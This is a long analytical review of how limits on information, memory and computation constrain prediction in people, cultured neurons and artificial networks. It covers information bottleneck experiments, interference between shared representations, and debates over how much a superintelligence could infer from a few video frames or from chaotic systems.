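Parker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Suboptimal human decision-making reflects an efficient information bottleneck on inference*, asked whether people's mistakes resemble those of an efficient system with limited capacity for information. Li (2025), in *A Study on Information-Efficient Inference in Human Decision-Making*, an undergraduate thesis from the same project, describes the experiments in detail. Participants saw five shapes for 1.5 seconds and then had half a second to choose which of two horses would win. Each shape was one of four kinds, with one strong and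 one weak kind favouring each horse. A strong shape multiplied the odds of its horse winning by about three, and a weak one by about 1.6. Each participant completed 200 practice trials and then 600 more.

From these choices, Li calculated how many bits each person's answers carried about the shapes and how many about the winner. For any given number of bits about the shapes, the information bottleneck gives the maximum possible number about the winner. In one version of the task, the results of 53 of 60 people were statistically compatible with this maximum, although their accuracy varied widely.

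In another version, a strong shape changed the odds nearly 14-fold and a weak one only 1.5-fold, so counting all shapes equally was a serious mistake. Only 15 of 30 people had results compatible with the bound alone. Another 11 matched the lower curve for someone who counts all shapes equally. Their rule was about as simple as possible, but a better one would have given them more information about the winner from the same number of bits about the shapes. The limit on bits therefore can't explain their whole shortfall, though the effort of weighing the shapes might.

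The budget also varied with viewing time and payment. When participants could look for 1.75 seconds instead of 0.75, their answers carried more bits about both the shapes and the winner, and their distance from the bound didn't change significantly. Paying for correct answers had a similar effect, but the evidence that it improved predictions was weaker, narrowly missing significance (p = 0.052) in a statistical model that accounted for the order of the paid and unpaid rounds.

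These results are consistent with an efficient bottleneck, but they don't establish where it is. Parker and colleagues show mathematically that, in tasks like this one, an efficient observer with limited capacity chooses exactly like an ideal observer whose final choice is noisy. A person who weighed every shape correctly and then answered erratically could produce the same data. Compatibility with the bound is also weak evidence if the experiment only failed to detect a difference.

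*Humans are resource-rational predictors in a sequence learning task* provides a useful independent measure of capacity. Participants predicted sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states, each with its own odds for the next symbol. Because the experimenters knew the process, they could calculate the best accuracy possible with any given number of bits of information about the hidden state. Most participants came close to the best accuracy possible with the number of bits they used, but remained well below the best accuracy possible on the task. Those who used more bits also did better on a separate test of memory for digits, which makes it less likely that the measured capacity reflects only careless answers.

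### Neurons in a dish and trained networks

*Prediction in cultured cortical neural networks* (Lamberti, Tripathi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test on living neurons that had never been part of a working brain circuit for the task. The researchers grew about 50,000 rat neurons on each electrode plate and stimulated them on average once every five seconds for 20 hours. Eight cultures received electrical pulses at a single electrode, and nine received flashes of light across the whole network. The gaps between stimuli followed a known random process, so the researchers could calculate how much the neurons' activity might reveal about the time until the next stimulus, given how much it revealed about the time since the last one.

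The cultures with a single stimulated electrode reached 66.7 per cent of this optimum, and those under the flashing light reached 30.4 per cent. Most of the predictive information was in the immediate response to each stimulus. When the researchers replaced those responses with activity from quiet periods, the peak in predictive information disappeared.

"Prediction" may be too strong a word for this. The next stimulus never came within a second of the last and most often came after about 1.1 seconds, so any trace of the last stimulus carries some information about the next. An observer could have predicted the stimuli from a simple clock that restarted at each pulse. The amount of predictive information also hardly grew over the 20 hours. There is some evidence of learning, though, because electrical stimulation changed the connections between neurons and prediction came to depend less on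 short-term memory.

Sarah Marzen, a co-author of this experiment, has run comparable tests on artificial networks. In *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2019) used 1,755 simple processes with at most four hidden states. They generated 5,000 symbols from each, trained several kinds of predictor on the first half and tested them on the second. The most capable were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks that learn what to keep in memory and what to discard.

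In one of these processes, ones always come in runs of even length between zeros. A predictor only has to remember whether the current run is odd or even, which takes one bit. A network with a single unit can do this if the unit resets at every zero and flips at every one:

h(next) = x(1 − h)

Here x is the latest symbol and h is the unit's current value. Training didn't reliably find such solutions. Marzen and Crutchfield's abstract gives a shortfall of up to 50 per cent, but their detailed results show accuracy averaging roughly 5 per cent below the optimum. In the worst cases, the best LSTM fell short by 5 per cent and the best simple linear model by 27 per cent.

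A method that searches directly for the process behind the data finds it almost every time, with far fewer symbols than the networks. The networks' shortfall can therefore be fixed and is not a fundamental limit. However, the comparison favours the search method, which has an excellent prior because it considers only processes of the right kind.

The gap was wider for larger processes. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield's 2023 benchmark used random processes with many hidden states, for which the lowest possible error is around 25 per cent. LSTMs made about 50 per cent more errors than that, or roughly 37 wrong predictions in 100. Another design, the next-generation reservoir computer, predicts from only the last few symbols. Fano's inequality shows that it must make at least about 60 per cent more errors than the minimum, or 40 in 100, even with a fairly long window. Those extra errors are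 unavoidable for that design because the missing information lies outside the window. An LSTM's memory can reach further back, so nobody has shown that its extra errors are unavoidable.

In the talk *Resource-rational prediction in real and artificial neural networks*, Marzen summarises this work more boldly. She says that neurons in a dish and people predict as well as their limited memory allows, and that LSTMs do the same when training data are scarce. The published figures for neuron cultures, 66.7 and 30.4 per cent, don't support so strong a claim. The claim about LSTMs can be consistent with their high error rates, because a network may use the few bits it keeps very well and still keep too few to predict accurately.

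Similar efficiency doesn't imply a similar method. In *Humans efficiently predict in a sequence learning task*, Marzen reports that some people appeared to predict like LSTMs. But in *How Well Do Neurons, Humans, and Artificial Neural Networks Predict*, she concludes that LSTMs are poor models of how people learn.

### What sets the budget

Each of these bounds gives the least possible error for a budget that has to be specified separately. In the coin example, raising the store from 500 to 750 bits cuts that error from 11 to 4 per cent. The theorems would still hold if people acted on 10,000 bits per second, so they don't explain the rate of about 10 that Zheng and Meister found, or give any reason to expect a machine to share it.

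More observations help too. The data-processing inequality applies to anything computed from one image, but a second photograph from another angle is a new source of information. The smudge indicates the direction of light correctly in three pictures out of four. If bumps and dents are equally common and a picture contains three independent smudges of this kind, following the majority gives the right answer 84 per cent of the time instead of 75. Three copies of the same smudge would not improve accuracy.

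A machine with room to store the original recording can also wait until it has a question to answer before compressing the recording and choosing what to discard. People can do something similar with notes and photographs, but not for a scene that nobody recorded.

Computation is also a limited resource. Shannon's limit assumes that the system can find and use the best code, however much computation that takes. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) therefore models people with separate limits on memory and computation. A system with plenty of memory may still fall short of Shannon's limit because it lacks the computation to find a good code. How far extra computation can close that gap is a separate question.

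Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, suggest that brains and artificial networks occupy different points on the same frontier between resources and performance. Brains have to save energy, so their neurons fire sparsely, while networks with abundant computing can be more densely active. As evidence that brains are efficient, Dittrich and Kinne cite motion-sensitive neurons in blowflies, which use up to about 90 per cent of their theoretical capacity under natural conditions. But a neuron can use that capacity to carry information the fly doesn't need, and the mathematics only rules out performance beyond the frontier, without showing that any actual system reaches it.

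## Why systems that generalise confuse several things at once

People can repeat back about seven random digits. When a display has more than four or five coloured squares, they quickly get worse at noticing whether one has changed colour. Rate-distortion theory treats the size of this memory as given, so it doesn't explain why a brain with billions of neurons can hold so little new material. A group of researchers around the Princeton neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen proposes that this limit is a consequence of generalisation, the ability to handle new cases by using what is already known about similar ones. On their account, a system that generalises has to reuse the same internal codes for many things, and those codes interfere when it handles several things at once. Artificial networks also have to generalise, so they would have the same limit.

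### Shared and separate codes

Suppose a system has to recognise ten colours and ten shapes. It could have one unit for each colour and one for each shape, 20 in total, and represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". This is a shared representation, because every other blue object also activates the "blue" unit. Alternatively, the system could have a separate unit for each of the 100 combinations. If objects also come in ten sizes, the shared design needs 30 units and the separate design needs 1,000.

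The shared design also learns from far fewer examples. Frankland, Webb and colleagues point out in *No Coincidence, George* that the number of examples needed grows linearly with the number of features if a system learns each feature once, but exponentially if it has to learn every combination. A system that has learned "blue" from circles and stars can represent the first blue square it sees.

A system that represents colour and shape separately can confuse objects when there is more than one. A blue square and a red circle activate "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", but so do a red square and a blue circle. With eight objects that all differ in colour and shape, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to match the colours to the shapes, so the system needs another 15.3 bits to record the right one. A system with a separate unit for each whole object doesn't have this problem.

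Similar features cause confusion too. Someone who knows that red berries are poisonous would be wise to avoid orange ones. A system makes this inference easily if its codes for red and orange overlap, but the same overlap makes it more likely to mistake red for orange.

### From multitasking to memory

The argument grew out of work on how many tasks a network can do at once. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) treat a task as a link from one kind of input to one kind of response, such as naming a colour aloud. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or a response, or if a third task links the input of one to the response of the other. For example, a network that has learned only to name colours aloud and to press a key for each shape can do both at once. If it then learns to name shapes aloud, every shape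 also prompts a spoken answer, which competes with the name of the colour. By this rule, a network that has learned every combination of its inputs and responses can do only one task at a time without conflict, however many it has learned.

Petri and colleagues trained 480 small networks on sets of 4 to 30 tasks. From each network's internal activity, they worked out which tasks shared representations and calculated the largest set without conflicts. This almost perfectly matched the largest set the network could perform together with 90 per cent accuracy. They also showed mathematically that the largest possible set grows in proportion to the size of the network. But the environment usually determines which tasks come up together, and the number of tasks a network can be expected to manage from an arbitrary selection grows much more slowly as the network gets larger.

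*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) explains why a system might share representations between tasks anyway. What it learns about colour while naming colours also helps it to press the right key for a colour, so sharing speeds up learning. With N kinds of input and K kinds of response, a shared design needs N sets of internal features, while a design with a separate set for each task needs N × K. In simulations, an ideal learner often chose the shared design, giving up the ability to multitask later in return for earlier success. However, the simulations assumed that sharing speeds up learning, based on earlier work with networks.

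Frankland and colleagues extend the argument to memory and perception. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller noticed that people can hold about seven items in mind and can identify a tone from a set of about five or six (2.5 bits of information). They have a similar limit when estimating the number of objects in a display. Miller suspected that the similarity was a coincidence. Frankland and colleagues argue that all these tests present new combinations, which favour shared codes, but score exact identification, which shared codes make harder. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "curse of compositionality", because the codes are composed of reusable parts. For example, the codes for a blue object in the upper left and a blue object in the lower right overlap because both contain "blue".

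Frankland and colleagues measure the overlap between two codes by counting the bits in which they differ. Suppose each of 1,000 objects has a code of 1,000 zeros and ones. With well-chosen arbitrary codes, every pair can differ in 500 places, so a system can still recover the right object after noise flips any 249 bits. Now suppose each code has three parts of 333 bits, for colour, shape and size, with ten possible values each. The codes for a small blue square and a small blue circle can differ only in the shape part. Some such pairs must differ in about 185 places or fewer, so the system is only sure to recover the right object after up to 92 flips. The effect is real, but Frankland and colleagues overstate the contrast by using a bound that would let the arbitrary codes differ in 991 places, which large sets of binary codes can't achieve.

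In an earlier manuscript, Frankland, Webb and Cohen say that their model precisely predicts people's error rates and response-time patterns in working-memory tasks. That makes interference a serious candidate for the cause of the human limit. It doesn't rule out other causes, since models with a limited number of bits also predict more errors when a display contains more items.

### A theorem about similarity

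*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) expresses the trade-off in exact formulas. A system sees two items, such as two hues, and then a third, the probe. It has to pick which of the first two is closer to the probe. The probe is a new hue chosen at random in the generalisation test, and one of the two original hues in the identification test.

The system treats every hue within a fixed radius of the probe as equally similar to it, and every hue beyond that radius as completely dissimilar. It picks each item with a probability proportional to the item's similarity to the probe, so it guesses when items tie. Let b be the average share of hues within the radius.

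In the generalisation test, the system is certain to be right if exactly one item falls within the radius, which has a probability of 2b(1 − b). Otherwise the items tie and it is right half the time:

generalisation = 2b(1 − b) + ½[1 − 2b(1 − b)] = ½ + b − b²

In the identification test, the correct item always falls within the radius. The other item does so with probability b, and the system then has to guess:

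identification = 1 − b/2

Both formulas hold for any uniform space, such as hues spaced evenly around a circle. If some regions are more crowded than others, generalisation is worse.

At b = 0.1, the system generalises correctly 59 per cent of the time and identifies correctly 95 per cent of the time. At b = 0.5, both figures are 75 per cent. Widening the radius further makes both worse.

With n items, every extra item within the radius adds another candidate to the tie, and the probability of correct identification becomes:

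identification = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

The theorem also gives a longer formula for generalisation among n items. The results for two and eight items are:

| Share counted as similar (b) | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Generalisation, 8 items | Identification, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 52% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 90% | 57% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 29% | 25% |

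Guessing among eight items would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. When the number of items, n, is large, the identification score is roughly 1/(nb), so doubling n halves the score. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this is why large networks have trouble with many objects at once, since they have learned representations suited to generalisation.

The formulas only partly support this explanation. With eight items, b = 0.1 gives better results than b = 0.5 on both tests. Generalisation among eight items is best at about b = 0.17, where both scores are around 57 per cent. Identification drops to 25 per cent only if the system keeps a radius that suits two items, and frequent training on crowded scenes would favour a narrower radius.

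### Which assumptions matter

Similarity usually declines gradually, without a sharp cutoff. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed this as a universal law of generalisation. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2024) supports the law for people, and *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland) supports it for artificial vision networks.

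Nurisso and colleagues also work out the case in which similarity declines in a straight line to zero at the edge of the radius. On a circle, the formulas become:

generalisation = ½ + b − 0.81b²

identification = 1 − 0.31b

At b = 0.5, this system generalises correctly 80 per cent of the time and identifies correctly 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent on both for flat similarity, so the curve for flat similarity does not limit all systems. That curve is universal only in that it applies equally to hues, dates or positions, provided that the space is uniform and the system judges similarity in the assumed way.

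The rule for choosing is just as important. Suppose the system with gradually declining similarity always picks the most similar item instead of choosing in proportion to similarity. It then identifies perfectly, because nothing is more similar to the probe than the probe itself. In the generalisation test, it fails only if both items lie outside the radius and it guesses wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − b)²/2. That is 87.5 per cent at b = 0.5 and rises to 100 per cent as the radius grows to cover the whole space, so the trade-off disappears. A machine doesn't have to choose in proportion to similarity, though doing so may be a reasonable model of a noisy decision.

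Nurisso and colleagues note that even with proportional choice, both scores approach 100 per cent if similarity falls exponentially and steeply enough with distance, and the system computes it with unlimited precision. Suppose similarity is e^(−μd), where d is distance and μ sets how steeply similarity falls, and two items lie at distances of 0.3 and 0.4 from the probe. The system picks the nearer one 73 per cent of the time if μ is 10, and more than 99 per cent of the time if μ is 50.

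At μ = 50, however, the two similarities are only about 0.0000003 and 0.000000002. If noise adds 0.001 to each, the system can only guess between them. At μ = 10 the same noise hardly matters, but when the other item is only 0.05 away from the probe, the system identifies the right one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent at μ = 50. Limited precision therefore forces a trade-off between recognising distant similarities and separating close neighbours.

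The theorem proves a trade-off only for systems that meet its assumptions, so it doesn't establish a limit for every system that generalises. Computers can easily store the tiny numbers in this example, so their arithmetic doesn't impose noise of 0.001. If a trained network has about that much noise, the noise comes from the network's design or from what the network has learned.

The theorem also leaves out the problem of matching colours to shapes. In the conference version of their paper, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it doesn't cover codes made of reusable parts. The theorem explains why a system may confuse red with orange, but it doesn't prove Frankland and colleagues' claim about combinations of features.

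### Tests on trained networks

Nurisso and colleagues first tested a small ReLU network, whose output units replace negative totals with zero. It had 50 inputs, each standing for a point on a circle, and only 10 internal units. Training it to reproduce its input improved identification but not generalisation. When they trained it to judge which of two points was closer to a third, both scores rose at first, but then generalisation fell while identification kept improving.

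Scores averaged over ten runs closely followed the formulas for similarity that declines in a straight line. The network also developed a radius of its own, because it gave distant points opposing codes and the output units turned the resulting negative similarities into zero. This is good evidence that training can produce the kind of similarity the theorem assumes. The late fall in generalisation is puzzling, though, because the training rewarded generalisation. Networks with more internal units had less interference and reached higher identification scores, so extra size eased the limit.

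A more realistic test used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. Nurisso and colleagues trained it further on 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. The training had two goals, telling species apart and placing evolutionary relatives close together. They varied the weight on the second goal from 0 to 1. A higher weight generally helped the network judge which of two species was more closely related to a third, but made it worse at identifying species.

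The result depended on how close two pictures had to be to count as similar. At a threshold of 20 on the network's internal distance scale, generalisation improved and identification declined. At 30, both improved over a network trained only to identify species. All the networks were the same size, so the joint improvement is evidence against a strict trade-off at that setting. Some of the losses elsewhere may have occurred because birds that look alike aren't always close relatives, so arranging pictures by ancestry can make it harder to recognise species by appearance.

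In a test without images, three language models with about 2 to 7 billion weights were given the birth years of two people and had to identify who was born closer to a third year. Accuracy fell as the third year moved further from both birth years, which suggested a radius of about 70 to 80 years. The researchers then gave the models lists of 2 to 100 people. The models never exceeded 70 per cent accuracy at finding who was born closest to a given year, but their accuracy at finding who was born in exactly that year was high and fell only slowly as the lists grew. If a tenth of all years counted as similar, the theorem would predict that the models could identify the right person among 100 only 10 per cent of the time. They could probably find the exact year by matching its digits, without judging similarity.

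The VLM tests used Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion). In 1,000 images, each model had to identify which of four black shapes near the corners was closest to a red cross. Both were reliable when the cross was near a shape and less accurate when it was far from all of them. Nurisso and colleagues take this as evidence of a limited radius. But a cross near the middle is almost equally far from every shape, so even a small error in measuring distance would lead to wrong answers.

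The colour test comes closer to the theorem. It used 5,000 images, each with 4 to 12 coloured squares labelled with letters. The models saw one of these images and a second image with a single square, and had to give the letter of the square closest to it in colour. When the colour matched exactly, accuracy fell as the number of squares grew, and the theorem's formula fitted the decline after the researchers adjusted b for each model. This is weak evidence on its own, because many other causes would also produce a decline.

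The models' scores for wrong letters are more informative. They were higher for hues close to the right one and levelled off for distant hues. The drop was almost a step for Gemma, much like the flat similarity in the theorem, and more gradual for Qwen. This supports the idea that these models have a limited radius, but it doesn't show that better generalisation makes them worse at identification. Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that nobody has yet demonstrated this trade-off in large vision-language models.

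### Paying in size or time

A system could keep two codes for hue, a broad one for generalising and a narrow one for identifying. With b = 0.5 for the broad code and b = 0.1 for the narrow one, it would generalise between two items correctly 75 per cent of the time and identify them correctly 95 per cent of the time. No single radius in the theorem gives both results. A second code of the same size only doubles the number of units for each feature, but the system also needs a way to select the right code for each question.

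A system needs 40 units to represent four features of ten values each if every value has its own unit, but 10,000 if every combination does. Learning all the combinations from examples would be even harder, but a system can also build codes for them by a fixed rule. Webb and colleagues mention one such rule, the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one code by every number in another. For ten colours and ten shapes, this gives a table of 100 numbers, with a cell for each pairing. A blue square and a red circle fill different cells from a red square and a blue circle, even if the system has never encountered those objects. The system doesn't need to learn each combination, but each added feature still multiplies the size of the table.

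Machines have another option, because an engineer can copy what a network has learned. After training one set of colour features on several tasks, the engineer can give each task its own copy. The network then learns as fast as one with shared features, and the only drawback is that it must be as large as one with separate features. Vision transformers already apply the same learned weights to every patch of an image while keeping a separate representation for each patch. But VLMs built on them still make binding errors. To answer a question about several objects, the network must combine information from different patches, and features can interfere at that stage.

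Handling items one at a time also prevents some confusions. If only the blue square is active, "blue" and "square" must belong together. But this doesn't help with the ties in the theorem. A system that can't tell red from orange will judge both to match a red probe, even if it compares them one after the other. Handling them separately helps only if concentrating on one item also makes its code more precise.

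Sagiv and colleagues calculate when working in turn is worth the time. Each correct task earns one unit of reward, but when the system works in turn, the second task earns C less than the first, the third earns 2C less, and so on. Shared features are the better choice as long as C is below:

C* = 2E[α](1 − T/B) / E[α(α − 1)]

Here α is the number of tasks that arrive together and E is an average over trials. B is the expected number of trials over the whole period on which a given task would succeed with shared features, and T is the corresponding number with separate features.

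In one of the simulated environments, 70 per cent of trials involve one task, and 10 per cent each involve two, three and four. The formula then simplifies to C* = 1.6(1 − T/B). Suppose the system reaches a 50 per cent success rate after 200 trials with shared features and after 400 with separate ones, and that both rates approach 100 per cent soon afterwards. Over 1,000 trials, B is about 800 and T about 600, so C* is 0.4. Sharing is worthwhile unless each additional place in the queue subtracts more than 40 per cent of a task's reward.

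Over 10,000 trials, B is about 9,800 and T about 9,600, and C* falls to about 0.03. Even a small delay then makes separate features the better choice, if the system has room for them. The same calculation might help explain why people have to do new tasks one at a time but can do some of them together after enough practice.

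## Arguments about what more computing could make up for

A larger network can keep separate codes for separate tasks, and a larger memory loses less detail. People can't enlarge their brains to get the same benefits. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) treats this fixed amount of computation as one of three limits that shape human minds, along with having little time to learn and no way to copy what one person knows into another person's brain.

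### Three human shortages

People have little time to learn because a life lasts less than a million hours and some lessons, such as how to recognise a tiger, allow very few attempts. A learner with so little data needs a good inductive bias, which Griffiths defines as anything apart from the data that influences the learner's conclusions. He argues that evolution supplied much of this bias. Machine builders can often collect more data instead. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need about 5,000 years to say as much.

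People have a fixed amount of computation, so they have to break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need about 50 moves, because they memorise a few dozen to a few hundred set sequences and work through subgoals such as completing one side. Computers have shown that 20 moves are always enough. Programs find the shortest solutions by searching, although Griffiths describes them as stored in a gigantic lookup table, which for 2⁶⁵ arrangements would fill tens of millions of terabytes. The contrast with human solvers still holds, because their method fits in a booklet and the shortest solutions have no structure that would let them fit. Go programs likewise make moves that experts find alien, which may slightly raise the chance of winning many turns later without serving any subgoal that a person could name.

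Brains are not directly connected to each other, and teaching, language and writing partly make up for this. An engineer can pass on what a machine has learned without any of these three, by copying its weights.

Some machines face the same shortages of data, computing power and communication that people do. A space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth has all three. Particle physicists have scarce data whatever computer they use, and a program that adapts to a new user has to learn from a few examples before the user gives up. Griffiths expects such systems to resemble people more than other systems do.

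*Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) argues that the brain's limited capacity is an advantage because narrow channels push neurons towards short codes that capture the structure of a scene, such as the triangle of two eyes and a mouth, and these codes carry over to new cases. This fits the finding that systems with shared codes need fewer examples. But an engineer can get short codes without scarcity by building a narrow layer into a large network and keeping the full recording elsewhere, whereas a brain can't widen a channel that turns out to be too narrow.

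### Speed, memory, copies and sensors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the physical advantages of machines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reprints the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through 2 billion cycles. A brain can therefore complete only about a hundred sequential steps in a second, so it has to do most of its work in parallel. Signals in nerve fibres travel at up to 120 metres per second. At that speed, two parts of a brain can be at most 60 centimetres apart if they are to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, while parts of a machine that signal at the speed of light can be up to 1,500 kilometres apart.

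Bostrom also cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. That is about a thirtieth of what a person would take in over a century at 10 bits per second, and much less than a cheap phone can store. Copies of a program could also pool their experience. Bostrom imagines a billion copies synchronising their databases regularly, so that each has everything any of them learned in the previous hour. This requires a common format, so two systems with different internal codes couldn't swap files directly.

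The data-processing inequality implies that speed and memory can't add information to a system's input. Copies of the system and extra sensors can add information if they observe different things.

The pace of events also limits what faster computing can achieve. Between two frames of ordinary video, 1/30 of a second apart, a 2-gigahertz processor completes 67 million cycles without any new data. *How smart could a superintelligence get*, on the website of the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes hypothetical minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people. For a mind 10,000 times faster, a laboratory experiment that takes a day would seem to last 27 years. Sandberg (2018) points out that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones, because they may be based on little data.

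### General relativity from three frames

Yudkowsky's (2008) short story *That Alien Message* is the subject of a long dispute about how much such a mind could work out while it waits. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to change, one each second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of 256. Over a month and a half, the changes encode about 4.2 million bits. Scientists notice that the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, which looks like a projection of objects from a five-dimensional space. Another grid arrives every ten years. The second shows how the objects move and the third how they accelerate, and by the fifth almost nothing surprises anyone.

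Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, argues that even Einstein used very little of the evidence his senses gave him. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. Relativity would then be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics, but he doesn't claim that the superintelligence would conclude it is true.

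Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction as his standard of comparison. This idealised method considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and applies Bayes' rule to all of them. Shorter programs get a higher prior, which in the usual version halves with each extra bit of length. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that this bound is extremely loose, since a few million bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2 to the power of a few million. Nobody can run the method, because it takes infinite computing power, and Yudkowsky would bet that no mind will ever come close to it.

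The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of the bits in a video have no bearing on gravity. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records hardly more information than a toy camera would. He grants that two images of a slightly rotated apple might reveal the existence of solid, three-dimensional objects. But each new frame adds less than the one before, and by the twentieth frame, the next one is almost entirely predictable.

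The fall also has many possible causes. The camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might accelerate by nature. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres off screen. A video of two falling apples would seem to count against his explanation, because they fall side by side and not towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. That force would move each apple by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that, because of an arithmetic slip.)

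Some arithmetic shows what three frames can settle. Suppose that they are 1/30 of a second apart, that the viewer knows the scale, and that the camera records how far the apple has fallen to the nearest millimetre. If the three readings are y₁, y₂ and y₃, their second difference gives the acceleration g:

y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = g × (1/30 s)² ≈ 10.9 mm

Each reading can be wrong by half a millimetre, and the middle one counts twice, so the errors can add up to 2 mm, or about 18 per cent. The viewer learns only that g lies within about 1.8 metres per second squared of the measured value. Even that assumes a known scale, without which a small apple nearby looks the same as a large one farther away. Three frames also can't show that the acceleration is constant, because a parabola fits any three readings exactly.

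At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by about one part in a billion. In this clip, that would change the second difference by about a hundredth of a nanometre, and the rounding error is nearly 200 million times larger. Even with a perfect camera, a follower of Newton could account for the change by adopting a slightly different value of g. The evidence that favoured Einstein came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an older estimate), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree.

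Under Bayes' rule, the apple video barely changes the odds between the two theories, because its likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. If the shortest program for general relativity is 20 bits longer than the one for Newton's mechanics, the prior favours Newton by 2²⁰, or about a million to one, and the odds are about the same after the video. A mind that kept track of billions of hypotheses might still include relativity among them. Yudkowsky's claim may therefore be true as he worded it, but relativity would be among the hypotheses almost entirely because the mind prefers simple laws, not because of the video. titotal refutes a stronger claim, that the mind would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability and relativity a fairly high one. He acknowledges that this is only one reading of the passage.

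A cruder rule might also rank above both theories. To predict the video from either theory, a program has to describe the apple, the light and the camera as well as the law of motion. The rule that a red patch moves down in growing steps fits three frames and takes far fewer bits. Researchers have used orbits to test whether trained networks learn such rules or the law behind them.

titotal illustrated his reply with pictures of an apple and some grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics, made without any simulation of Newton's gravity or Einstein's. An animation could match a real photograph pixel for pixel, and no amount of computing could then tell the two apart from the image alone. That is a ceiling, but only for this input. With a good telescope and several decades of Mercury's positions, the same mind could find strong evidence for relativity.

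### When better measurements hardly help

For some questions, even much better instruments bring little. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so an initial error δ₀ becomes about δ₀e^(λt) after time t. The constant λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows about 2.7-fold. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size Δ, which happens at:

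T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Measuring a chaotic system's initial state a thousand times more precisely extends how far ahead it can be predicted by only about seven Lyapunov times. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that even unlimited intelligence would soon reach a low limit on how well it could predict such systems.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing between three round discs of radius R = 2 cm, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm. Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths a tiny distance b apart. The two paths meet the curved disc at slightly different angles and leave it in directions that differ by at least 2b/R. After crossing the gap, they are at least 2Lb/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2L/R, which is 5. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres,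 grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and nobody can then tell whether the ball will hit or miss the next disc.

Heninger says 12 bounces is the limit for any intelligence, because he assumes quantum mechanics forbids locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That assumption is wrong for an object this heavy. Gravitational-wave detectors already measure far smaller movements of heavy mirrors. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the uncertainty principle would allow an initial error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than he assumes. But correcting this only raises the limit from 12 bounces to about 22, so his main point about precision still holds.

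The weather may be stricter still. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in clouds, which grow faster than errors in whole storm systems. Suppose that a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and predicts storms seven days ahead. Halving the boxes brings in smaller eddies. If errors in these grow twice as fast, the finer model gains only half of seven days, and the next halving gains half as much again:

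7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Selz and Craig write in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect* that simulations suggest tiny disturbances reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. If so, even infinitely small grid boxes in a weather model would never extend the forecast beyond that, though nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way.

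Palmer describes an earlier experiment in which the same two researchers made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models the small-scale errors then grew rapidly, as the theory predicts, while in an AI model called Pangu they hardly grew. Forecasts that stay close together for a long time are therefore no evidence that such a model can forecast beyond the two-week limit. Averages are easier to predict than details, just as a city's climate is easier to predict than its weather on a given day. Heninger and Johnson add that even averages become unpredictable if the chaotic behaviour itself changes unpredictably over time.

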